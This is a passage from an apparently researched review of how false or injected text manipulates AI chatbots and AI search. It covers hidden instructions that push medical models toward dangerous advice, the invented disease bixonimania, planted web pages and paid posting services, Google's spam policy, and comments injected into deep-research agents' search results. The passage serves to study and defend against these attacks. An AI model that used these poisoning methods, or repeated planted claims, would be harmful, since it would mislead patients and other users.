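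The test shows that the attack can work on these models, which is all the researchers designed it to show. It included too few runs to estimate reliably how often the attack would work. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, and four in five with one as low as 28%. The runs also used only one scenario and one attack, so they provide no evidence about the warfarin question or other wordings.

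The paper suggests that Claude 3 Haiku's resistance "proved limited" because the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave way. This comparison is weak because the models faced different attacks. Haiku received invented evidence in the third turn, while Sonnet received a refined set of hidden instructions in the first. The results don't show whether the newer model was more vulnerable or the newer attack was more effective.

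### What an attacker in the browser already controls

Code that can rewrite a patient's message in the browser can often rewrite the displayed answer too, so an attacker could show advice to take thalidomide without manipulating the model. The browser test shows that the models will adopt dangerous text, but not that this weakness gives such an attacker much more power.

Attacking through the model has some advantages. The model writes advice that fits the patient's situation and can answer follow-up questions consistently, so the attacker doesn't have to prepare replies or run another model to write them. A filter that looks for altered web pages might also miss the attack, because the chatbot did produce the words on the screen.

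Lee and colleagues argue more broadly that the same kind of text could arrive through a plug-in, a retrieved document or a health record, where the attacker does not control the screen. These routes are more worrying, but the experiment's result may not apply to them. The added text in the experiment was part of the patient's own message, which a model is supposed to act on. Retrieved text has a different role, even if models often treat it the same way.

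Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, tested 13 freely downloadable models with malicious instructions in the user's question and with malicious text in a retrieved document. Depending on the model, between 64% and 98% of answers were severely harmful when the instructions were in the question, and between 2% and 64% when the text was in a document. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the rate was 68.7% with the question and 1.6% with the document. But for every model, at least 53% of answers in the document condition were moderately harmful or worse.

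The high rates may be inflated, because a language model judged the answers and the researchers counted its unreadable verdicts, 27% of the total, as severe harm. The low rates can't contain many such verdicts, so it is fairly safe to conclude that some models resisted the worst advice when it came from a document. The position of the text may not explain the whole difference, because the two conditions used different sets of questions. The researchers also assumed that the system had already retrieved the malicious document.

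Models with medical training were no safer in this test. Five of the six medical models gave severely harmful answers to at least 88% of the manipulated questions, a higher rate than any of the seven general models. The sixth, MedGemma 27B, did so for 67%. A hospital that chooses a specialised model for its medical knowledge still has to test how the model handles hostile text.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, gave models real hospital notes along with malicious instructions and asked for treatment recommendations. The rate at which GPT-4o recommended dangerous drug combinations rose from 1% to 61%, with a margin of error from 54% to 68%. In a separate task, the share of patients for whom it recommended vaccination fell from 88% to 6%. This is a firmer estimate than five runs of one scenario can give,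 but the attacker again controlled the instructions that accompanied the patient's information.

The alteration can also be in an image sent with the question. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions hidden in images made models significantly worse at detecting malignant lesions. A patient who uploads a scan or photograph may have no way to notice the hidden instructions.

### Evidence from 2026 models

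No one seems to have directly repeated the *JAMA Network Open* conversations on a 2026 model. Lee and colleagues published only a redacted example of their added text and share the rest with journal editors and qualified reviewers on request. That is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the work harder to repeat independently.

MedMisBench is the closest substitute, because many of its false sentences resemble extracts from guidelines or hospital documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 changed 36.1% of its correct answers after one false sentence, compared with 39.9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three companies have since released newer models.

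These rates are lower than in the thalidomide test, but they don't show that models improved. The thalidomide attack was refined to produce one particular answer, while Zhou and colleagues had a language model write tens of thousands of false sentences without adjusting them to the model under test. They also used single exam questions, so their results don't show how long bad advice lasts in a conversation.

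Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce failures. It lowered GPT-5.4's failure rate from 39.6% to 36.1% but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 61.7% to 65.0%. It made the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite more accurate on the unaltered questions, but the model's failure rate on questions containing a false sentence rose from 37.5% to 54.0%. The Gemini models may have used the extra reasoning to work out the consequences of the false rule instead of checking whether it was true.

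Correct information in the same context made much more difference. When the models saw a true statement supporting the right answer alongside false statements supporting all the wrong ones, the average failure rate fell from 51.5% to 18.7%, and the stronger commercial models stayed below 10%. A patient's message rarely includes such a correction, but a chatbot that searches the web may find one. On a small set of especially hard questions, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a search tool and having it verify its sources cut its failure rate from 81.5% to 16.1%. Flash-Lite still failed on 40.7% with the same help. A chatbot that searches well may be considerably safer than the models without search used in most of these experiments, if the pages it finds are accurate.

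The panel of clinicians, students and researchers also reviewed a sample of 89 answers that models had given to altered questions. They judged that 34 (38%) were wrong, incorporated the false claim and could cause serious harm. Another 41 were wrong but less dangerous. Because 84% of the sampled answers were wrong in total, the sample probably contained more failures than the benchmark as a whole, so the 38% figure is not an estimate of how often chatbots endanger patients. It also does not measure whether a patient would have followed the advice.

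## The invented eye disease that chatbots described as real

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, put invented evidence on the public web, whereas Lee and colleagues had added theirs to a private conversation. In early 2024 she and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania and published blog posts and two fake papers about it. By April, chatbots were describing it as real, and in November an article in a peer-reviewed medical journal called it an emerging condition. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026.

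### The condition and the two papers

Bixonimania supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light, such as that from screens. Osmanovic Thunström, who teaches medicine and psychology students, wanted to show them how text gets from the web into a chatbot's answers. She told Feltman in the *Scientific American* podcast *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she expected text from a university researcher to carry more weight than text from a company, so she invented a researcher and a university.

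The first blog post appeared in March 2024. The team then posted the papers on Preprints.org, a server that publishes research before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) went online on 26 April. Its abstract gives a prevalence of about 1 in 90,000 people and describes a program that detects the condition with 92% accuracy. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and describes a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light increased eyelid pigmentation by 15%.

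The team left many signs that the work was fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The title of the second paper ends with "an r-BS design", its participants are "fifty made-up individuals", and its funding comes from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, at least one of the papers also contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". It was presumably in the first paper, since it is not in the second.

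A dermatologist would notice other problems. The second paper reports results for skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has only six types, numbered I to VI. It also defines blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red.

Much of the rest looks like an ordinary medical paper, with ethics approval, p-values, a section on limitations and nine references. Three of the references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published the word anywhere. The first paper's abstract contains no joke or admission, so someone who read only the abstract would have little reason to suspect a hoax.

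The server screened both papers but stopped neither, approving the first paper ten days after receiving it and posting the second within two days. Pacheco-Torgal (2026), in *The Case of a Disease That Never Existed*, argues that the screening failure was more obvious than the chatbots' failure, because an automatic check against a register of research institutions would have exposed the fake university in seconds. Such a check would probably have worked here, but a more serious forger could claim to work at a real university.

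### What the chatbots answered

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much exposure to blue light. Smithsonian magazine also reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit bixonimania. Perplexity, an AI search service, said the condition affected one person in 90,000, according to La Nación (2026).

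Some of these answers are better evidence than others that the chatbots had taken in the planted text. A language model can produce a vague description of a word it has never seen, as Copilot may have done. Perplexity's figure is much stronger evidence because it matches the number in the first paper's abstract. Some of the questions described coloured eyelids and blue light without naming the condition. When a chatbot answered one of those with "bixonimania", the invented word showed that the answer came from the planted text.

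The dates suggest that the papers were not necessary for chatbots to describe the disease as real. The first paper was available only for the last five days of April, and the second went online in May, so any earlier answers must have relied on the blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström had expected the blogs to have little effect because there were so few mentions of the condition, and she told Feltman she was surprised when the chatbots picked up the posts.

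The speed also suggests that the chatbots found the text by searching the web, because collecting text, training a model and releasing it usually takes many months. Osmanovic Thunström's explanation starts with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. Training could explain later answers, and errors learned that way would remain after the papers were removed from the web.

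When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out, said that she spent a lot of time in front of a screen and mentioned that she was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. The chatbot then went through several other conditions before it suggested bixonimania. A patient with pink eyelids would therefore have heard about several real conditions first, and might have stopped asking before bixonimania came up.

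After the *Nature* report, several chatbots began giving corrected answers. This is weak evidence that they had become better at recognizing unreliable sources, because a search for the disease's name now returned news articles about the hoax. Testing whether they had improved would require another invented disease.

### How the claim reached a medical journal

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) described 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. It appeared in November 2024 in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that belongs to the Springer Nature group. In a passage about screens, the paper called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and said that research on the mechanism was under way. It cited the second fake paper.

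The invented disease offered a convenient explanation for why their patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. But bixonimania did not match what they had seen, because the fake paper described pink eyelids and 246 of the 250 patients had brown or brownish-black discolouration.

It is not clear how the reference got into the article. The authors may have read only the abstract, or taken the reference from another source or an AI tool. They probably did not read the fake paper closely, since its methods section describes the participants as made up.

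*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication, following questions from *Nature*. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editors lost confidence in the "accuracy or provenance of the work" because of three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The notice contains no allegation that the authors invented their patient data, and they disagree with the decision.

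While the *Cureus* article stood, it made the claim look more credible, although nobody had produced any evidence for it. The article was a real study, but it cited the fake paper, which had itself cited studies that did not exist. Someone who looked up bixonimania could find it in a peer-reviewed journal, next to data from 250 real patients. The *Cureus* sentence also left out the fake paper's jokes, so a reader had to follow the reference to find any warning.

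Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation also made language models treat the disease as more real. This is plausible, because a reranker would probably score a journal article as more credible than a preprint. But she does not compare answers from before and after the article appeared. Asking the same questions with and without the article in the search results would test this directly.

Retraction may not break this loop completely. The *Cureus* notice is a separate document with its own identifier, so a system that fetches only the article could miss it. In another case, the editors of the *Journal of Enzyme Inhibition and Medicinal Chemistry* retracted a review of cancer drugs because they could not verify its references. According to their *Statement of retraction* (2026), the review will stay online with a "Retracted" watermark on every page. A person looking at the page will see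 the watermark, but software that extracts the text might not preserve it.

Retractions are also rare. Cureus reports 227 retractions among the 108,394 articles it had published by the end of April 2026, or about 0.2%. That figure covers only problems that somebody found and the journal acted on. The bixonimania citation was unusually easy to recognise because the people who invented the disease could say it was made up.

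A joke can enter the medical literature as fact even when no chatbot is involved. Retraction Watch (2025) reported the retraction of a case report about "ectopia cordis interna", also known as Tin Man syndrome, whose images appear to have come from a satirical paper published in 2015. According to the retraction notice, the authors could not provide the necessary documentation.

Language models also sometimes invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit by the same team that flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in published biomedical papers. In one paper on bladder surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. A journal can catch many of these by checking whether each reference exists. The bixonimania reference would have passed that check, because the fake paper was on a real server at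 the address given.

### Why the hoax succeeded

The invented name probably mattered most, because it created a data void. A search for the word could return only the team's own text or copies of it, and medical sources don't publish rebuttals of diseases nobody has heard of. Liu and colleagues' posts about made-up concepts on ordinary web platforms also benefited from data voids, as do false stories about obscure political subjects.

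The format of the papers may also have helped, because it gave the chatbots a prevalence figure, a trial result and a list of references to repeat. Osmanovic Thunström had expected systems to give preprints little weight, since almost anything can appear on a preprint server. But she did not publish the same claim under another disease name only in blogs, so her experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of having no competing sources.

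It is also unclear whether the chatbots received the admissions. A retrieval system often passes on only an abstract or a few passages, and the clearest admissions were in the body of the papers. If a model received only the first abstract, it summarised the text accurately but was wrong to treat it as reliable. Describing the disease as real after receiving the sentence "This entire paper is made up" would be a worse failure. Researchers could distinguish between these cases by giving models the complete paper and asking whether the condition exists.

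### The missing control and the evidence on harm

The experiment shows that a few posts by unknown authors could get an invented disease into the answers of major chatbots. The team published example answers but did not report how many times it asked or how many answers expressed doubt, so there is no success rate to compare with other attacks.

The experiment also had no control. The team could have asked the same chatbots about a second invented disease that it had never published. If the chatbots had described that one as real too, some of the bixonimania answers might have been guesswork. Critics made a similar complaint about an earlier hoax, in which John Bohannon, a journalist writing for *Science*, sent a fake paper to open-access journals. Many accepted it, but as *Physics Today* noted, he had not sent it to subscription journals for comparison.

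There is also no evidence of harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the case in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards as *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). Its AI-generated summary describes the chatbots as misleading users, but identifies no patient who believed or acted on the answer. Pacheco-Torgal reports that Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist, which is reasonable advice for someone with a persistent eye problem. The same method could do more damage if the invented disease seemed to require a dangerous drug. It could also make money for someone selling a treatment, and the second fake paper even recommends research into special eyewear and skincare products.

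Some controlled experiments have put fabricated medical documents directly in front of the model, while Osmanovic Thunström left the chatbots to find the false material. Zhou and colleagues did this with false guideline extracts. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) gave a fake prescription, a crude template with placeholder names, to freely available models that answer questions about medical images. It swayed some of the models. Social pressure from someone with no stated qualifications could also reverse the models' answers within three turns, so a model may change its answer even without a document.

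### The ethics of planting false papers

Publishing false medical research can mislead people who never agreed to be in an experiment, such as patients who ask a chatbot about their eyes and doctors who search the literature. The second fake paper claimed ethics approval and informed consent for a trial that never took place. Its licence allowed anyone to copy and redistribute it.

Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the team had consulted physicians, patients and others to make the project as harmless as possible. She also warned that other people might use the same method maliciously, which is a reason to expose the weakness. The choice of disease supports her defence, since mistaken worry about pink eyelids is unlikely to cause serious injury. The jokes were a weaker safeguard because they protected only people who read the papers.

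It is harder to explain why the papers stayed online for so long. Editors retracted another of Bohannon's hoaxes, a 2015 study about chocolate, shortly after publication. *Scientific Hoaxes and the Predatory Paradox* describes this as a way to keep false data out of later research. Preprints.org did not withdraw *Bixonimania* until 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it and three days after the *Nature* report. The team already had answers from several chatbots in spring 2024. If the papers had come down that summer, Banchhor and colleagues might never have cited one in November. The experiment would then have lacked its evidence about medical journals, but it would still have shown most of what it did about chatbots.

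## False web pages repeated by AI search

Osmanovic Thunström's team wrote several blog posts and two papers to get an invented disease into chatbots' answers. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, got an invented contest into chatbots' answers within a day, using one page on his personal website.

### An invented hot-dog contest

Germain titled his article "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. He listed fictional reporters, and some real ones who had agreed to take part, below himself. His site gets little traffic, but Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, he recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's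 Best Anything*, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, copied his text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Claude may have been better at detecting that the page was unreliable, or its search may not have found the page yet.

The test was easy because hot-dog-eating journalists were a data void. Google's figures showed no measurable search interest in them, and no page except Germain's covered them. He filled another data void with a page about traffic police officers who hula-hoop. During the podcast, its host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, typed that subject into Google, and the AI Overview described two of his invented officers. This showed that the false answers were not confined to Germain's own account or computer.

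Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival ranking with herself in first place, but the AI answer still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, debunking a false page can make its claim harder to displace from AI answers. But this was a single attempt, and Germain says other things could have gone wrong.

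Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. The answers soon changed. When Gizmodo asked which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, Google's AI Overview replied that there were "no prominent tech journalists known for competitive hot dog eating". ChatGPT made up a hypothetical ranking of four well-known reporters. Only after more questions did it mention Germain's page, which it described as a hoax. As with bixonimania, these corrections came after news coverage, so they are little evidence that the next false page would fail.

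Germain also found companies using the method to sell products. AI answers repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies were free from side effects. They also recommended hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts, drawing on press releases that promoted those firms. An ordinary search engine can return the same pages, but a reader who opens one sees whose site it is and can discount a company's praise of itself. An AI summary may repeat the praise without showing who published it.

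### Ten services and 27 planted articles

Germain's test shows that the method can work but not how often. Liu and colleagues measured its success rate in March and April 2026 on four services aimed at English speakers (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) and six Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao).

To find out where to publish, they first put 120 questions about products, technical matters, news and opinions to each service and collected 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Wenxin. Reddit was cited most on Google and Grok, and YouTube on Perplexity. Some services relied heavily on their owners' sites. Baidu owns Wenxin, and Baidu's sites received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on other services.

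On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a service's ten most-cited sites, though posting on some of them was still hard. Reddit, for example, required new accounts to build up a reputation with other users, and its communities strictly deleted unwanted posts.

The team then published an article on each of three subjects on nine platforms, for 27 articles in all. The subjects were an invented technique for spacecraft fuel tanks called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented ergonomic keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years.

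Every article contained made-up names, phrases or numbers as markers. The articles on the protocol, for instance, credited it with reducing cavitation (the formation of bubbles in the fuel) by 94.7% and cited an institute that does not exist. Before publishing, the team checked that the markers did not appear in the services' answers or in web searches, so a marker in a later answer could be traced to the articles.

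The researchers asked each service the same questions every day for a week. Doubao cited the articles about the protocol on the first day, ChatGPT took several days, and DeepSeek and Qwen never cited them. In the table, "later answers" are those a service gave from the day it first cited an article on that subject.

| Subject | Services that cited the articles | Later answers that cited them | Later answers that repeated a marker |
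|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) |
| Future of junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |

These percentages exclude services that never cited the articles, and answers from the days before the other services first cited them. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a marker. Doubao repeated markers most often, in 23 of its 35 later answers about the protocol (65.7%).

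A citation often had no visible effect on the answer's wording. On the protocol, Perplexity cited the articles in 37% of its later answers but never repeated a marker, while Google cited them in 45% and repeated a marker in 6%. A marker in an answer also did not necessarily mean that the service endorsed the claim, because the researchers counted markers without judging how the answer presented them.

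### Subjects with competing pages

The articles on the other two subjects mostly failed. Seven services never cited the articles on junior programmers, and only three answers repeated a marker from them, such as the made-up statistic that AI completes 91.3% of the tasks once given to junior developers. So many people had already written about this subject that nine new articles made little difference.

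The keyboard result is more surprising, because the keyboard was as fictional as the protocol. But the researchers asked about it as a shopper would, first about what would suit a situation and then about which product to buy, and many real keyboards could answer those questions. A data void may therefore depend on how someone asks as well as on the subject. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause, since the three subjects differed in several ways.

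A follow-up on ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a television show and a late-night soymilk stall, produced stronger results with only three posts about each. Of 2,100 answers, 28.8% repeated a marker. The rate was 56% for a photography project. It was zero for an aroma storage box, apparently because the services misread the product's name. DeepSeek again cited nothing.

For ethical reasons, the team avoided medicine, money, politics and public safety, so it has no direct evidence about questions such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. The closest comparison is the debate about programmers, which also had plenty of existing coverage. The results there suggest that a handful of new posts would usually have little effect.

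Where an article was published also mattered. For each of five little-known travel destinations, the team wrote two matching articles and put one on a platform the services often cited and the other on a platform they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform surfaced first in all five pairs. On the best of the other platforms, it took 20 posts to get any response.

In that test, the 40 articles on the self-hosted WordPress site went uncited for a week, whereas Germain succeeded with a single page on his own site. A possible reason is that the destinations were real places that other people had written about, while nobody else had covered his contest. His site also belonged to a working journalist and may have had a better standing with search engines. Neither test varied these factors separately.

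More posts on a favoured platform were followed by more citations, though not in proportion. One post on Sohu, a Chinese media site, received 24 citations, and 20 posts received 128. Each set of posts was about a different invented subject, so the subjects may explain some of the difference.

The team deleted all 27 articles after eleven days, but Doubao still cited the ones on the protocol during the next four days, perhaps from stored copies. A false claim may therefore keep appearing in AI answers for a while after a website takes it down.

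Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, tested what happens when false pages compete with an official denial. Makosiewicz, who works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei. Xarumei's website denied various rumours on a page of official answers. Three false sources contradicted that page and each other: a blog post, a Reddit discussion with a supposed insider, and an article on the publishing site Medium that posed as an investigation.

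Makosiewicz asked eight AI products 56 questions, many of them based on false assumptions. Gemini and Perplexity repeated the planted claims in 37% to 39% of their answers. Two versions of ChatGPT repeated them in under 7% and cited the official page in 84% of their answers. Claude repeated none of the planted claims, but it also didn't use the official page and kept answering that the brand did not exist.

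The Medium article was the most effective of the three. It first debunked the blog's more obvious lies, then gave its own false founder, warehouse and production figures. The official page said only that the company did not publish such figures, so only the false sources gave numbers. An official denial may therefore protect a company less well than a specific fact. The test is suggestive at best, because Makosiewicz graded the answers personally, the brand was new and fictional, and Ahrefs sells a tool for monitoring what AI products write about brands.

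### The trade in AI visibility

Generative engine optimization (GEO) grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of getting pages to rank highly in search results. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 firms that sell GEO. Advertised starting prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language market and from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in the Chinese market. Most firms write or rewrite a client's web pages and monitor how often AI answers mention the client.

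Some firms also advertise coordinated posting on several platforms. The paper gives their number as three in the text but six in its table of providers, and all six serve the Chinese market. These are the firms' own descriptions, which don't establish that the services work.

In the $14 purchase, which required no technical skill, one vendor did deliver what it sold. The researchers posed as academics seeking publicity for a recent publication about PedoSAT, an imaging technique they had made up. The vendor posted from established accounts that had previously promoted unrelated businesses. Doubao then cited one of these posts and repeated its markers, which no service's answers had contained before the purchase.

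A manufacturer that publishes accurate specifications in clear language makes AI answers better, even if it does so to sell more. The PedoSAT posts, by contrast, were false, and the accounts hid who had paid for them. Hidden payment is hard to detect from outside because, as Liu and colleagues point out, an AI answer links to a page without showing who paid for it or why.

A harder case is what marketers call a self-promotional listicle, a list of "best" products in which a company ranks its own product first. Lily Ray, the search consultant who had tipped off Germain, studied these lists in the business software market in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*. She found 184 such pages from 146 brands among the sources of AI Overviews, and their number had grown sharply in 2025. She attributes their success to another void. Before AI search, few companies wanted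 to show human readers such openly biased pages, so the lists had little competition for questions about the "best" product.

A list that ranks its publisher's own product first is hard to call deceptive on the company's own site, where the publisher's name is at the top. The company may also sincerely believe that its product is the best. The list becomes misleading when an AI answer presents the ranking as an independent judgment, so whether it misleads people depends partly on how the AI company uses the page.

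### Google's spam policy of May 2026

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the definition of spam in its search policies. The old definition covered techniques that "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into ranking content highly". The new one covers attempts at "featuring content prominently", and one of its two examples is "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google presented this as a clarification of existing rules, according to *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* (Schwartz). *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) links the change to the BBC's reporting. A site that breaks the policy may rank lower or disappear from Google's results.

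Google enforces its policy mostly through automated systems, which it revises in "spam updates". One update ran from 24 to 26 June (TechWyse, *Google's June Spam Update Is Complete*, 2026). Another followed in August and was reportedly aimed at mass-produced AI text (Montti, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, 2026). In late October, Google extended its guidelines to a new category of spam in user-generated content (Montti, *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, 2026). None of this shows how many pages Google has penalised specifically for trying to influence AI answers.

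*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why manipulation is difficult to stop at its source. John Mueller of Google was more optimistic in an interview reported in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026). Asked about tactics such as self-promotional lists, he advised against them and said that Google's systems would eventually catch up. His "eventually" implies that some of these tactics still worked at the end of October, more than five months after the policy changed.

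### The measured effect on self-ranking lists

Ray's June study provides the best available measurements of Google's response. She collected AI Overviews for 100 searches of the form "best help desk software" on 15 April, 15 May and 8 June. Google cited a company's own self-promotional list 323 times, and in 224 of those cases (69%) the answer did not recommend that company.

In some cases the list may even have helped competitors. For the query "best survey software", Google cited two lists from the company Pollfish but did not recommend Pollfish. It recommended Qualtrics, SurveyMonkey, Google Forms and Typeform, which Pollfish had also listed, and cited Pollfish's article for each.

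Ray repeated the exercise in the autumn. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI Overviews cited these lists 38% less often than before. When they cited one, the answer left out its publisher 83% of the time.

The fall in citations suggests that the lists had become less useful to their publishers, but it is weak evidence that the May policy was the cause, because Google had apparently started acting earlier. According to Ray, dozens of sites that used the tactic heavily saw a sharp drop in search traffic around 20 January. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that AI citations of lists of all kinds fell by 30% between December and January. Many of the sites that lost traffic had also published AI-written pages in bulk, so the lists may not have been the main reason for their losses.

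Ray's studies also lack a comparison that would help interpret the 69% and 83% figures. Most companies left out of the answers were little known, and Google might not have recommended them even if they had never published a list. Pollfish's competitors are well-known products that many other pages recommend, so they might have appeared without Pollfish's help. Comparing similar companies with and without such lists, before and after publication, would show whether the lists helped, hurt or made no difference. Ray warns that outsiders can't be sure how Google makes these choices. Her consultancy works with companies that Google has penalised, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject.

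Her explanation is still plausible. She argues that Google now bases its recommendations on how widely other sites discuss and link to a brand, even when it takes information from the brand's own list. This would make it harder for a small company to promote itself with one page, but it would not help when no other site discusses the subject, as with Germain's contest.

### Pages that break no other rule

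Google's policy gives a general definition, then lists specific abuses such as hidden text, bought links and mass-produced pages. Germain's article fits none of them. It was a single page on his own site, and all of its text was visible. A company that publishes one list ranking itself first is in much the same position, although one that publishes hundreds may break the rule against mass-produced content.

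Other parts of the policy cover some false pages. Its section on scams and fraud covers "intentionally displaying false information about a business or service", which could apply to false claims that gummies are free from side effects. Its rule on user-generated spam covers spammy forum posts and accounts, so it could apply to comments planted in existing discussions or to some of the posts that a GEO vendor sells. The policy is less likely to cover the press releases that Germain found behind recommendations. Google bans placing content on an established site mainly to borrow its ranking, but it lists press release services among the examples that do not break this rule.

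Germain's page appears to fall under the general definition, because he wrote it to manipulate AI answers, and Google reserves the right to act against "any type of spam practices we detect". The policy therefore probably covers pages that break no other rule. But the definition is hard to apply, because it depends on deception or manipulation, and an author's purpose is rarely clear from the page. Germain announced his purpose, but without that announcement, the same article could have been a joke that Google's software repeated as fact, and its author would have done nothing wrong. A company's list of the best help desk software could likewise be an attempt at manipulation or an honest sales pitch.

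Google could avoid judging motives by changing how its AI uses such pages. The AI could decline to answer when only one unknown site supports a claim, or point out when a company has ranked itself first. Either change would also help with honest mistakes and jokes. Declining would disadvantage new businesses, since a shop that opened last week may have only its own website as a source. Claude's answers about Xarumei were an extreme example, because Claude would have said that a real company in the same position did not exist.

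Penalties also take time, while Germain's claim reached AI answers within a day. The policy covers only Google's own search products, so a page removed from Google's results would still be available to ChatGPT, Perplexity or Doubao, which repeated Liu and colleagues' markers far more often than Google did.

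## Forum comments that change AI research reports

Germain and Liu's team published new pages and had to wait for AI search to find them. Someone who adds a comment to a popular Reddit discussion doesn't have to wait, because search engines already return the discussion. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, the Cornell Tech research that Southern cited, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested how much such a comment could change the reports of deep-research agents. In their main test, about 13 words added to a single search result put an invented product or service into 22% to 37% of the reports, depending on the agent.

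### Pages that keep coming back

The team began with 230 questions for which a search was likely to return user-generated content and a false answer could do harm, such as how to cancel a subscription or which cryptocurrency to buy. GPT-5.1 rephrased each question in ten ways. To save money, the team tested a random sample of 11 topics, each made up of one to three original questions and their rephrasings, for a total of 176 questions. The largest topic, cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service, had 33 questions.

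Three freely available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered the questions using Google's search results and GPT-4o-mini. Pages from eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, counted as user-generated content. They made up 16.7% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. More than half of the user-generated pages came from Reddit.

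These shares probably overstate how much user-generated content agents retrieve in general, since the team chose questions that people tend to discuss on forums. But the list of eight platforms is incomplete. Some example reports cite Comcast's customer forum and the review site Yelp, where the public can also post.

The team called a page recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on the same topic. STORM had 163 recurring user-generated pages, Co-STORM had 54 and OmniThink had 40. Two is a low threshold, and rephrasings of one question would return similar results on any search engine. But some pages recurred far more often, including one that STORM retrieved for 16 questions. That page is probably the basis for the paper's statement that a single page can appear for up to 48% of a topic's questions (16 of the 33 about Xfinity). The maximum may be higher, because OmniThink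 retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 questions, which is as many as the product-comparison topic had.

An attacker can find such pages by typing likely questions into Google and noting which forum threads keep appearing. The attacker doesn't need to know which agent people use, because the agents' sources overlap. STORM and Co-STORM had 181 recurring pages between them and shared 37.

The number of recurring user-generated pages varied widely by topic. STORM had 48 about Xfinity but only one about weight-loss supplements, and the other two agents had none about supplements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other sources, such as health authorities' websites, dominate searches about supplements. The same is probably true of questions about warfarin and ibuprofen. If so, a forum comment would have little chance of reaching the answer.

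### A comment added inside the laboratory

Posting spam on Reddit would have misled real people, so the team instead wrote a program, GeoStorm, that intercepted search results on their way to the agent. GeoStorm added promotional text to the target page's entry only if that page was already in the results, so the agent still had to find the page through its own searches.

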